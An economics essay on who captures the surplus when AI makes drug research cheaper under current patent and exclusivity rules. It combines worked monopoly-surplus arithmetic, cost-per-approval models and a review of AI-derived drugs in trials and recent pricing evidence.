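# Who captures the surplus from AI-accelerated research under current patent regimes

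## The surplus from a new drug and how a patent divides it

A patent is a temporary monopoly that a government grants to an inventor. In medicine, it lets a company sell a new drug for far more than the drug costs to make, and the company relies on those profits to pay for its research, including the many projects that fail. AI is now making parts of that research faster and cheaper. The gain may go to patients and the insurers and health services that pay for their treatment, and also to the companies that own the patents, the companies that build the AI, and their investors. Medicines are a natural place to study who gains because patents matter more there than in most industries. Syed notes in *Does Pharma Need Patents?* that even the sharpest critics of the patent system have tended to make an exception for drugs, but disputes that exception.

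According to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), the top scientists at GSK, Novartis, Eli Lilly and several other large drugmakers say AI has cut the time they need to produce new molecules and move them into human trials by as much as half. If the cost of finding a drug also fell by half, the company would save money, but the drug itself would be the same. Patients would be better off only if it sold for less, reached them sooner, or would not have existed at the old cost. Otherwise the company, or whoever sold it the AI, would keep the saving.

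### What there is to divide

Surplus is what a product is worth to its users minus what it costs to make. A patient who would pay 80 for a treatment that costs 10 to produce creates a surplus of 70 by taking it. The price determines only how that 70 is divided. At a price of 55, the patient keeps 25 and the seller keeps 45. Consumer surplus is the share that goes to patients and whoever pays for their treatment, and profit is the seller's share.

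Profit here is measured before subtracting the cost of research. The standard diagram of a patent monopoly (Scherer 2015) assumes a constant cost per unit and treats up-front research spending separately. A firm pays for research once, before it sells anything, and the amount does not depend on how many patients the drug reaches. Some of the later profit covers that spending, the cost of failed projects, and the return that investors demand for risk and waiting. Profit beyond what was needed to get the research done is called rent.

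Suppose demand for a drug is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of treatments sold in a year. Nobody buys at a price of 100, and each cut of 1 in the price adds one buyer. Each treatment costs 10 to make. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple, and only their proportions matter.

A company with a monopoly earns (P − 10) × Q, which equals 90Q − Q². This is largest at Q = 45, where the price is 55 and the yearly profit is 45 × 45 = 2,025. The 45 buyers value the drug at between 55 and 100, so their combined consumer surplus is 1,012.5. Another 45 people value it at more than the production cost of 10 but less than 55. They go without, and the 1,012.5 of surplus lost as a result is called the deadweight loss.

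When the monopoly ends, other manufacturers sell copies, and competition pushes the price down to 10. Now 90 people buy the drug, profit disappears, and consumer surplus rises to 4,050 a year. Suppose the drug is useful for thirty years, with fourteen years of monopoly and sixteen of competition.

| | Each monopoly year | Each year with copies | Whole 30 years | Share of total | Share, discounted at 5% |
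|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 55 | 10 | | | |
| Treatments sold | 45 | 90 | | | |
| Company's profit | 2,025 | 0 | 28,350 | 23% | 32% |
| Consumer surplus | 1,012.5 | 4,050 | 78,975 | 65% | 52% |
| Deadweight loss | 1,012.5 | 0 | 14,175 | 12% | 16% |

The 23% in the table is the innovator's share, the fraction of the drug's total lifetime surplus that goes to the firms that developed it. (If the total leaves out the surplus that nobody received, the share is 26%.) With a straight demand line, the monopolist takes half of each year's possible surplus, so the 23% is half of the fraction of the drug's life that the monopoly covers.

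Discounting, which gives less weight to money or benefits the later they come, raises the innovator's share because the monopoly years come before the years of low prices. The innovator's share is 23% without discounting and 32% at a discount rate of 5% a year. At 10% it reaches 39%, and consumers' share falls to 41%. The drug and its prices are the same in each case, so an estimate of the innovator's share means little without the discount rate used.

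### Patents, regulatory exclusivity and copies

The TRIPS treaty sets minimum patent standards for members of the World Trade Organization. With limited exceptions, countries must offer patents for products and processes that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use. The owner of a product patent can stop others from making, using, selling or importing the product. Protection must last at least twenty years from the filing date.

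A drug company cannot use all twenty years of a patent's term, because it files long before it can sell the drug. Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, found that the first patent application comes on average 26 months before human trials begin. The trials and the regulator's review then take up more of the term. The United States gives some of this time back through a patent term restoration programme, run in part by its drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Small Business Assistance* guidance on the programme describes the larger profits from shutting out direct competitors as the intended incentive to innovate.

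The division of surplus depends on market exclusivity, the time a drug sells without competition from a copy, whatever the legal reason. The fourteen years in the example are realistic for some drugs. Durvasula and Ouellette describe the asthma drug Singulair, which had a single patent. The FDA approved Singulair in 1998 and a generic on the day the patent expired in August 2012.

Regulatory exclusivity is a period, separate from the patent term, in which the drug regulator will not approve a copy. It starts when the drug is approved, while the patent term starts at filing. The periods in the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* include five years for a new chemical entity, seven years for a drug that treats a rare disease, and three years for certain new clinical studies. A drug may have both a patent and an exclusivity period, only one of them, or neither. If sixteen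 years passed between filing and approval, the patent would have four years left, and a five-year exclusivity period would outlast it. TRIPS also obliges countries to protect the test data that companies submit to regulators against unfair commercial use, but it doesn't specify for how long.

A generic is a copy of a chemical drug, and a biosimilar is a near-copy of a biological drug, which living cells produce. Copying is cheap mainly because the maker of a generic does not repeat the original trials. Syed builds on this point, arguing that drug research produces both knowledge of a compound and trial data showing that the compound is safe and works in people. Trials account for around 70% of research costs even in the studies that the industry prefers. The case for protecting an invention rests on the gap between what it costs to create and what it costs to imitate, and that gap becomes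 very large when a regulator lets a rival rely on the original company's data. AI that finds compounds cheaply narrows the gap for the compound but not for the data.

A drug's list price is its published price. Its net price is what the seller keeps after rebates and discounts to insurers and other large buyers. With a list price of 80 and a rebate of 25, the net price is 55, which is the figure used in the example. List prices can therefore rise without changing how sellers and payers split the surplus.

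Insurance lowers out-of-pocket costs for 92% of Americans, Durvasula and Ouellette note, so many patients who would refuse a drug at the monopoly price receive it anyway. That makes the deadweight loss smaller than a simple diagram suggests. But insured patients also do not hold prices down to what a drug is worth to them. In the example above, profit is always smaller than the drug's value to the people who take it, because no buyer pays more than the drug is worth to them. Durvasula and Ouellette think the US market does not guarantee this. Their hypothetical drug gives 20,000 patients a year a tenth of an extra year of life each. At $100,000 per year of life, that is worth $200 million annually, yet the company earns $800 million. Development costs $400 million and has a one-in-ten chance of success. Five years of exclusivity make the drug profitable, but even one year leaves society worse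 off than if nobody had tried to develop it.

Another simplification is that the price falls to production cost on the day the monopoly ends. In practice, prices take time to come down, and sales do not always rise. Durvasula and Ouellette cite work by Darius Lakdawalla and Tomas Philipson, who found that use of a drug, generics included, often falls after the patent lapses. A likely reason is that the original company stops promoting it. The 65% for consumers is therefore probably too high, by an amount that varies from drug to drug.

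### Who can claim a part

In the example, the consumers are patients and payers, meaning insurers, public health services, and the employers and taxpayers who fund them. The sellers are large drugmakers, which run trials and sell worldwide, and biotechs, smaller firms that typically discover a compound and then license it or sell themselves to a larger company. Economists use the term complementary assets for what a firm needs besides the invention to earn money from it, such as trial capacity, data, factories and a sales network. Large drugmakers already have these assets. Some of the scientists in the Ya Libnan article expect their decades of experience and data to be an advantage over AI companies such as Anthropic.

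AI companies may sell tools to these firms or develop drugs themselves, and investors have put a great deal of money into both plans. The start-up Xaira launched with $1 billion in 2024, and Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company, raised $600 million in 2025 (Santoro, 2026). Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, reports that Isomorphic has received a further $5 billion and that Anthropic and OpenAI have entered biotechnology. These investors will want a return from the 28,350, or from a larger total.

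Public funders of science also have a claim to the surplus, although they rarely hold the patent on the finished drug. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why basic research needs public funding. It yields information whose only use is in further research. Charging for that information is difficult and would slow the work that builds on it, so private firms will do too little basic research. Universities and government did most of it in Arrow's day, and largely still do. Governments also subsidise the later stages of drug development. Santoro gives the example of the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards work on rare diseases with exclusivity, a tax credit for clinical testing and waived fees. Taxpayers can thus pay for a drug twice, through the research budget and through the monopoly price.

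### How long a patent should last

William Nordhaus gave the classic explanation in 1969 for why a society might accept fourteen years of monopoly despite the deadweight loss. A longer patent leads firms to do research they otherwise wouldn't, but it also prolongs the high price of drugs they would have developed anyway. The best length is the one at which an extra year adds as much benefit as harm.

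Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate the model in a few symbols. Let c be the cost of a research project, p its chance of success, π the yearly profit under monopoly and t the length of the patent in years. Leaving discounting aside, a firm goes ahead if

p × t × π ≥ c

so the shortest patent that will get a given drug developed is c ÷ (p × π). The model ignores the effect of patents on later inventors who build on earlier ones, which is a serious omission in some fields.

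If the example drug's monopoly lasts fifteen years instead of fourteen, the company gains 2,025 and consumers lose 3,037.5. The difference of 1,012.5 is lost to society, and this loss recurs for every such drug that would have been developed anyway. Suppose another drug has the same demand, but its research costs 29,000 and is certain to succeed. Fourteen years of monopoly would bring in 28,350, so no firm would develop it. Fifteen years would bring in 30,375, so a firm would. After subtracting the research cost, society would gain about 77,300, of which the company would keep 1,375 and consumers the rest. This gain would outweigh the extra loss on 76 drugs that would have been developed anyway.

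This arithmetic favours long patents, but it assumes that the additional drug is as valuable as the others and that an extra year of protection brings extra research. The last projects to become profitable may well be less useful to patients, and they may resemble Durvasula and Ouellette's hypothetical drug. The evidence that longer protection increases research is thin. Studies of national patent reforms, including one of Japan's 1988 reform and one covering 60 countries over 150 years, found no measurable rise in domestic research. These studies are limited evidence, because companies develop drugs for a world market and one country's law changes their prospects only a little. David Abrams found that a 114-day lengthening of US patents coincided with 21% more patent filings, but firms had probably just timed their applications to benefit. Budish and colleagues' best guess from cancer trials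 is that one more year of patent protection would raise research investment by 7% to 24%. They offer it only as an illustration, because it assumes that shorter trials attract investment solely by leaving more patent time. In 2016 they concluded that almost half a century of work had produced essentially no credible estimate of the effect, and Durvasula and Ouellette still treat the question as open in 2026.

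The same formula gives a first answer for a drug found with AI. Suppose that research on the drug in the example cost 20,000, of which 30%, or 6,000, went on finding the compound. The company made a rent of 8,350 over fourteen years. If AI halves the cost of finding the compound, research costs 17,000 and the rent rises to 11,350. The monopoly price doesn't depend on the research cost, so it stays at 55 and patients gain nothing. The result is different for a drug with the same demand whose research would have cost 30,000. No firm would have developed it, since the expected profit was 28,350. If finding the compound is again 30% of the research cost, halving that part lowers the total to 25,500 and the project goes ahead. The company makes a rent of 2,850, and consumers receive 78,975 from a drug that would not have existed. Whether AI mostly adds rent or mostly adds new drugs therefore depends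 on how many projects fall just short of being profitable without it, which nobody has measured well.

Cheaper research also shortens the minimum patent that a given drug needs. In the first of these cases, the minimum falls from 9.9 years to 8.4. Boldrin and Levine, two economists well known for their opposition to patents, argue similarly in *IP and Market Size* (2016) that protection should shrink as markets grow. In the formula, a larger market raises π and cheaper research lowers c, and both shorten the minimum length. Since the twenty-year term does not adjust to either, companies keep the gain unless rivals or payers force them to give it up.

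### Why an established seller gains less

Arrow's 1962 paper gives another reason why it matters who makes the next invention. A company that already earns 2,025 a year from a drug gains only 475 a year by replacing it with a better one that earns 2,500. A newcomer that found the better drug and displaced the old one would gain the whole 2,500. Economists now call this the replacement effect, because most of the monopolist's earnings from the new drug replace earnings it already had.

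Arrow proved that the incentive to invent a method that lowers production costs is always greater when the inventor licenses it to a competitive industry than when a monopolist invents it for its own use. With the same demand line, if a new method cuts the cost of a treatment from 40 to 10, a monopolist's profit rises from 900 a year to 2,025, so the invention is worth 1,125 to it. An outside inventor who licenses the method to a competitive industry can charge at most 30 a treatment, because the firms can always go back to the old method. At a price of 40 the industry sells 60 treatments, and the inventor collects 1,800. The inventor earns more because a competitive industry produces more, so the cost saving applies to more treatments.

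In this example, the price stays at 40 while the licence lasts, so the inventor keeps the whole gain. If the old cost had been 60, the inventor's most profitable price would have been 55, and buyers would have gained a little immediately. Arrow concluded that, while their rights last, inventors capture all of the realized benefit of a modest improvement but only part of the benefit of a radical one. He took this as a tentative sign that markets are biased against major inventions.

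How far the replacement effect applies to drugs depends on the definition of monopoly. Arrow meant a market that no other inventor can enter. He considered a temporary monopoly closer to competition if newcomers were free to bring in their own inventions, and a patent on one molecule usually leaves rivals free to look for another. If a rival is going to replace the old drug anyway, the established company loses that drug's 2,025 a year whoever makes the discovery, so it has a strong reason to find the successor first. The replacement effect should therefore be strongest where a company has little to fear from newcomers, for example because few others can afford the trials. AI that makes molecules cheap to find only partly weakens this protection, since a newcomer with a better molecule still has to pay for the trials or find a partner who will.

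## What AI has changed in drug research so far

The value of AI to drug research depends on which part of the work it makes cheaper or more reliable. Drug projects go through a series of stages, and most fail at one of them.

### The stages and their costs

Drug research starts with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and alter it until it is potent and selective enough to test in animals. Three phases of human trials follow. According to *当AI开始寻找新药* (滕 and 王, 2026), a company usually gives the drug to 20 to 100 people in phase I, mainly to check safety and find the dose. Phase II involves several hundred patients and is the first serious test of whether the drug works. Phase III, with 300 to 3,000 people, has to confirm the benefit before a regulator reviews the results.

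*How to Improve R&D Productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) models the cost of these stages in millions of dollars. The model starts once researchers have chosen a target, so it leaves out the basic research behind that choice.

| Stage | Years | Cost per project | Chance of passing | Projects needed per approval | Cost per approval | With cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an active compound | 1.0 | 1 | 80% | 24.3 | 24 | 94 |
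| Developing it into a lead | 1.5 | 2.5 | 75% | 19.4 | 49 | 166 |
| Optimising the lead | 2.0 | 10 | 85% | 14.6 | 146 | 414 |
| Animal tests | 1.0 | 5 | 69% | 12.4 | 62 | 150 |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 15 | 54% | 8.6 | 128 | 273 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 40 | 34% | 4.6 | 185 | 319 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 150 | 70% | 1.6 | 235 | 314 |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 40 | 91% | 1.1 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 13.5 | | | | 873 | 1,778 |

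A company has to start about 24 projects to get one approval. A phase III trial is by far the most expensive single item, but few projects get that far. The last column adds the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 11% a year. Investors wait ten years or more for a return on money spent on discovery, so the first three stages make up 25% of the cash spent but 38% of the full cost. The 30% assumed in the earlier example is between the two.

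The model dates from 2010, and the odds in trials have worsened since. In the table, 11.7% of the drugs that enter phase I win approval. *A Drug Has to Answer 5 Questions, AI Made Only One Cheap* (Búza, 2026) cites a count by the data company Citeline in which 6.7% of the drugs that entered phase I between 2014 and 2023 won approval. Phase II is still the biggest hurdle. According to FDA reference figures quoted by 滕 and 王, about 33% of drugs move on from it.

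Costs and failure rates also differ a great deal between diseases. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* puts a phase III trial of a simple new chemical at $32.8 million, about a fifth of the figure in the table. Fewer than 5% of cancer drugs make it through all three phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

### Why estimates of the total cost differ

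Published estimates of the cost of an approved drug range from about $700 million to $2.6 billion. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, used confidential data from ten companies. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used companies' public accounts. Sertkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, modeled costs stage by stage from trial contracts and FDA data. A team at the research institute RAND (2025) inferred costs from the size and length of each drug's trials. All the figures below include spending on failed drugs and the cost of capital.

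| Estimate | Basis | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106 drugs from ten companies | mean $2.6 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63 drugs approved 2009–2018 | median $985 million, mean $1.3 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | industry data for 2000–2018 | mean $879 million |
| RAND | 38 drugs approved in 2019 | median $708 million, mean $1.3 billion |

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Sertkaya and colleagues use the same data to estimate $173 million for the successful drug alone, $516 million with failures, and $879 million once the cost of capital is added. Estimates also depend on the rate chosen for capital. *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, a 2021 review, found that capital made up 33% to 51% of the total in four studies, and that the rates ran from 7% to 14.4% a year.

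Averages are also sensitive to a few very expensive drugs. In the RAND study, dropping two of the 38 drugs lowers the mean from $1.3 billion to $950 million. Estimates also depend on which companies are included. DiMasi's ten firms developed their compounds in-house, while studies based on public accounts tend to cover smaller companies, because large ones seldom report spending drug by drug.

Discovery is the part of a drug's cost that is hardest to measure. Companies rarely have discovery costs for a specific drug, so researchers divide a company's total budget among its products, and their estimates depend on how they divide it. This makes AI's effect on cost harder to measure, since discovery is where AI has made the most visible difference. For a firm deciding whether to start a project, the relevant cost includes failures and capital, because the firm must expect to earn those back.

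### What AI has done before the trials

Insilico Medicine, a biotech that designs drugs with generative AI, provides the best-known example of faster discovery. Its software picked the protein TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, and then designed a compound to block the protein. The work took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation*.

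General-purpose models can now do some of this work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 targets. Búza notes that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked. Two outside laboratories had to make and measure all 1,320 to find out which.

In October 2026 Anthropic described its work with six drug developers in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude*. The journalist 龙 gives the results for each partner in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*. At Divergence Labs, which works on food allergies, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month with almost no human help. Early screening found 20 that strip the allergy antibody IgE from immune cells, three of them better than the standard drug. BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in ten weeks and improved binding more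 than tenfold. Scientists at Generate Biomedicines used Claude to redesign a genetic component of a cancer therapy. With one version, which was 70% shorter than the standard one, immune cells made about ten times as much of the receptor they need to find a tumour.

The most widely reported result involved paperwork at Enveda, another partner, where manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. The time people spent on the review fell from more than 25 hours to less than three, a cut of 89% (Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). Claude also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that would normally take about three months.

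Large drugmakers report similar savings. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, Merck produced a first draft of a trial report in 80 hours instead of 180, and Takeda prepared an application to start human trials in 3.7 hours instead of about 100. But writing is a small part of a project that lasts more than a decade. The same article gives an average of 83 days from final trial data to an approved report. If AI removed all 83 days after phase III, the full cost per approval in the model would fall by about $42 million, or 2%. For a drug that sells well, reaching the market 83 days earlier would be worth more than that.

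Anthropic has also started developing its own drugs. It bought Mithril Medicine, a company run by one person, Cody Tranbarger, who used Claude to coordinate contracts and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. Tranbarger took a treatment for a rare childhood muscular dystrophy from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months. Anthropic does not expect human trials to start before the end of 2028.

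### AI-derived drugs in human trials

Insilico's drug, now called rentosertib, has gone furthest of those designed with generative AI. The company tested it in 71 patients at 21 Chinese hospitals in a phase IIa trial, a small early version of phase II. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that patients tolerated it well and that the effect grew with the dose. After 12 weeks, the volume of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres on placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

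Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a phase III trial on 9 September. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026). The main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity over the year.

A psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, reached this point earlier. The biotech Nimbus developed it with the software company Schrödinger, whose programs combine physics simulations with machine learning. Takeda, which now owns the drug, reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase III trials. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition, so Insilico describes its own trial as the first for a drug from *generative* AI.

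At least five other prominent candidates have failed or been dropped:

- DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Exscientia designed it, and its partner Sumitomo gave it up after phase I although it appeared safe.
- EXS-21546, a cancer drug. Exscientia stopped it after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this kind had little effect.
- BenevolentAI's dermatitis drug, which fell short in a trial.
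- REC-994, from Recursion, which showed limited efficacy.
- VRG50635, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial.

*After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* (Endpoints News) covers the first three, *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) covers the Recursion drug, and *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) covers the Verge drug. Failures are normal in drug development, and at the success rates in the table, about four in five drugs that enter phase I would not get through phase II.

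The usual source on whether AI-derived drugs do better than others is a 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they identified 75 AI-derived compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase I results, 21 had succeeded, or about 87%, which is well above the usual rate. Of the ten with phase II results, four had succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

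One explanation, given in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), is that Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and whether the body absorbs and clears it as intended, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI has become good at designing molecules, but this does little to correct a wrong idea about the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a less flattering explanation from Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes so far have worked on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

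The numbers are too small to decide between these views. Four successes in ten in phase II are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that companies use the label "AI-discovered" both for drugs where AI helped at one step and for drugs that AI designed throughout. Reviews from September and October 2026 still rely on the 2024 count. Bilodeau's survey in July 2026 found that the advantage in phase I may not last into later trials.

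### What each kind of gain is worth

In the model by Paul and colleagues, if AI halved the cost of the first three stages of drug discovery, the full cost per approval would fall from $1,778 million to $1,441 million, a saving of 19%. If those stages also took half as long, the saving would grow by about $30 million, because investors would wait less for their money.

Now suppose discovery costs what it did before, but AI raises the success rate in phase II from 34% to 50%. A company then needs 3.1 phase II trials per approval instead of 4.6, and fewer projects at every earlier stage. The cost of everything up to the end of phase II falls by 32%, from $1,416 million to $963 million. Phase III and the review still cost $362 million, so the total is $1,325 million, about a quarter less than before. Discovery would have to become two-thirds cheaper to save as much. With both improvements, the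 total is $1,096 million.

The data and trials company IQVIA reaches a comparable result with a similar model. In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D*, it estimates that a company saves $383 million per approval by moving from a median phase II success rate to one in the top quarter.

If AI really raised phase I success from 54% to 87%, and the drugs that passed did as well in phase II as before, the cost per approval would fall by about $416 million. But if the extra drugs that passed phase I all failed in phase II, the company would pay for more phase II trials without gaining any more approvals, and the cost per approval would rise by about $195 million. The four phase II successes among ten drugs suggest that the first case is closer to the truth, though ten drugs is a very small sample.

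### Whether trials are still the bottleneck

Búza, who invests in biotech start-ups, argues that cheap design mostly lengthens the queue for trials. The number of drugs in development has almost quadrupled, from 5,995 in 2001 to 22,940 in early 2026, and each needs patients and years of testing before anyone can tell whether it works. Trials have also become slower. Drugs approved between 2014 and 2018 spent almost seven months longer in human trials than those approved in the previous six years. At the 20 companies that spent most on research in 2020, the average cost of a new drug rose from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Deloitte. These numbers cover projects that mostly began before current AI tools existed, so they are weak evidence of what the tools can do. They do show that any savings have yet to appear in companies' total costs.

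Some of this time is hard to remove. Rentosertib's phase III trial measures the loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks, so the last patient to join will need a year of treatment however quickly Insilico found the molecule. Faster recruitment would shorten the trial. So would a measure that predicted the yearly loss from a few weeks of data, but regulators would first have to trust that measure.

Szalay, of the AI biotech Turbine, accepts in *AI in drug discovery* that trials will always be necessary but argues that AI can reduce the number that fail. By his estimate, cutting the failure rate at each stage by a fifth, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. In Paul and colleagues' model, the same change lowers the cost per approval by 39%, a little less than he suggests but still twice the saving from halving discovery costs. Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021), whose figures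 Szalay uses, also conclude in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* that success in the clinic matters most, and that choosing which compound to take forward therefore deserves the most attention.

AI may improve that choice by linking a target to a disease through genetic data, identifying the patients most likely to respond, or finding flaws in a trial's design before it starts. Bristol Myers Squibb, one of Anthropic's six partners, uses Claude to analyse trial plans and estimate their chance of success, work that normally takes days. The two companies plan to study in 2027 whether this raises success rates in early development. The chief executive of Novartis says such tools could shorten the path to market from about 12 years to seven or eight and improve the odds of approval, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions*.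 Since discovery and animal tests take 5.5 years in the model, a saving of four or five years would have to come partly from the trials.

Szalay also explains why it is difficult to improve predictions in patients. To learn which patients respond to a drug, a model needs data from patients who took it, which don't exist before the trial. Even afterwards, a tumour has usually changed by the time the patient returns, so researchers can't test the same case twice. AI models can be trained on plenty of data about proteins and molecules, but much less about how patients respond to new drugs.

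The two kinds of gain also differ in how many new drugs they bring to patients. A company that can pay for 46 phase II trials will end up with about ten approved drugs if 34% of those trials succeed, and nearly 15 if 50% succeed and it can also afford the additional phase III trials. If AI only makes discovery cheaper, the same 46 trials still produce about ten drugs, unless the company spends the savings on more trials.

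## Whether cheaper research lowers drug prices

Cheaper research does not necessarily lower drug prices, even though drug companies often defend high prices by pointing to research costs. It is reasonable to expect AI to reduce those costs. In the cost model by Paul and colleagues, halving the cost of discovery lowers the full cost of an approved drug by 19%, and adding a better success rate in phase II brings the saving to 38%.

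### Why research costs do not set the price

By the time a drug goes on sale, the company has already paid for the research. This spending is a sunk cost, and it is the same whatever price the company charges, so the company wants the price that will earn it the most from then on. In the running example, the yearly profit at a price P is (P − 10) × (100 − P), which is 2,025 at a price of 55 and 2,000 at a price of 50. Charging 50 instead of 55 would lose the company 25 a year, whether it had spent 20,000 on research or nothing.

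Suppose AI halves the research cost of this drug, from 20,000 to 10,000. That is a bigger saving than either improvement in the cost model would bring. The price stays at 55, so patients and payers gain nothing. The company still earns 28,350 over fourteen years of monopoly, so its rent rises from 8,350 to 18,350.

If a rule tied prices to research costs, prices would fall as research became cheaper. A price that just repaid research costs of 20,000 over the fourteen years would be about 31, and with research at 10,000 it would be about 19. Under the cost-recovery argument, prices should fall this way, but while the monopoly lasts nothing forces the seller down to either price.

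Buyers do get part of a saving in manufacturing, because the company then earns more on each extra treatment and lowers the price to sell more. If the production cost fell from 10 to 4, the most profitable price would fall from 55 to 52, so buyers would get half of the saving. AI that improves manufacturing could therefore lower a drug's price a little, but AI that finds the compound would not.

Companies are right that they must earn back their research spending across all their projects, failures included, or investors will stop funding them. But this determines which projects go ahead. Once a drug exists, its price depends on what buyers will pay and on whether they have an alternative. (Rival drugs for the same disease can push the price down, and cheaper research may bring more of them.)

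### New drugs instead of cheaper ones

The best reply to this objection is that cheaper research changes which drugs exist. Suppose half as many people would buy a second drug at any given price. The most profitable price is again 55, and fourteen years of monopoly bring in 14,175. No company develops this drug if research costs 20,000, but one does if research costs 10,000, and the drug's users gain about 39,500 over thirty years.

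| | Research costs 20,000 | Research costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First drug: price | 55 | 55 |
| First drug: company's rent | 8,350 | 18,350 |
| First drug: consumer surplus | 78,975 | 78,975 |
| Half-size drug: price | not developed | 55 |
| Half-size drug: company's rent | 0 | 4,175 |
| Half-size drug: consumer surplus | 0 | 39,488 |

Most of that gain comes after the monopoly ends. Users of the half-size drug receive about 7,100 during the monopoly and 32,400 in the sixteen years after copies arrive, so a longer monopoly would take away much of the benefit.

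If research costs 20,000, a drug needs a market at least 71% as large as the first drug's to be worth developing. Cutting the cost to 10,000 lowers that minimum to 35%. The cost model gives smaller savings: a 19% saving lowers the minimum to 57%, and a 38% saving lowers it to about 43%.

The split of the total gain between companies and consumers depends on how many drugs lie in that range. If AI brought one half-size drug for every ten drugs that companies would have developed anyway, companies would gain about 104,000 and consumers 39,500. The gains would be equal at about one new drug for every 3.5 that companies would have developed anyway.

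Nobody has yet measured how many new drugs follow from cheaper research, but studies of market size offer a rough guide, because in a simple model of a firm's decision, halving a project's cost has the same effect as doubling its expected profit. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used the ageing of the US baby-boom generation, which shifted demand between types of drug for reasons unrelated to progress in the laboratory. They found that a 1% larger market attracted 4% to 6% more new drugs, including generics. Pierre Dubois and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), used sales in several countries and counted only new chemical entities. Their preferred estimate is much smaller, about 0.23% more new drugs for each 1% of additional revenue.

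The higher estimate can't hold for large changes. If a market grows by 1% and each drug still needs the same revenue, the market can support about 1% more drugs. The response may be weaker than that because companies develop the easiest drugs first, or because some of the extra money bids up the price of scarce trial sites and scientists. AI would ease part of the second problem, since it reduces the need for scarce labour.

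Dubois and colleagues' estimate implies that halving research costs would add about 17 new drugs for every 100 that companies would have developed anyway. If the 100 resembled the first drug and the 17 resembled the half-size one, companies would get about 61% of the combined gain and consumers 39%. If the number of drugs instead rose in proportion to revenue, it would double, and consumers would get about 74%. With the more realistic 19% saving, the Dubois estimate implies only about 5% more new drugs.

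### What companies charge

*Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* (Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues, 2022) found almost no correlation between research spending and price among 60 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. Research spending included the cost of failed trials and of capital. Its correlation with the list price of a course or year of treatment was −0.02. For the 20 drugs with net prices a year after launch, the correlation was 0.08, also indistinguishable from zero.

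Wouters and colleagues found that a drug's price depended on the kind of disease it treated. In one of their models, a drug for a rare disease cost about 17 times as much as a comparable drug for a common one. Among the 38 drugs that the French health technology agency had scored for added benefit, price did not depend on how much the drug helped. They conclude that US companies "charge what the market will bear".

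Companies rarely publish research spending for individual drugs, so the study's sample covers less than a fifth of the approvals in those years. A company can also recover high research spending by selling to many patients at a modest price, so a defender of the cost argument would look for a link between research spending and total revenue instead of price per patient. The study still rules out the simplest version of the argument, that drugs are expensive because they were costly to develop.

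Launch prices have meanwhile risen. The *2026 Launch Price and Access Report* (2026) comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US non-profit that judges whether drugs are worth their price. It found that the median net price of a new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose 35%, from $190,000 a year in 2022 to $257,000 in 2025 (Gardner, 2026, *Most new drugs are still too costly at launch, ICER says*). Most of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, and the median fell by 2% in the last year. Changes in the mix of drugs affect these figures, because gene therapies can cost millions. But the median for small-molecule drugs, which are often pills, also doubled, from about $98,000 to $199,000 (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Median new drug launch net price is $257,000 per year*).

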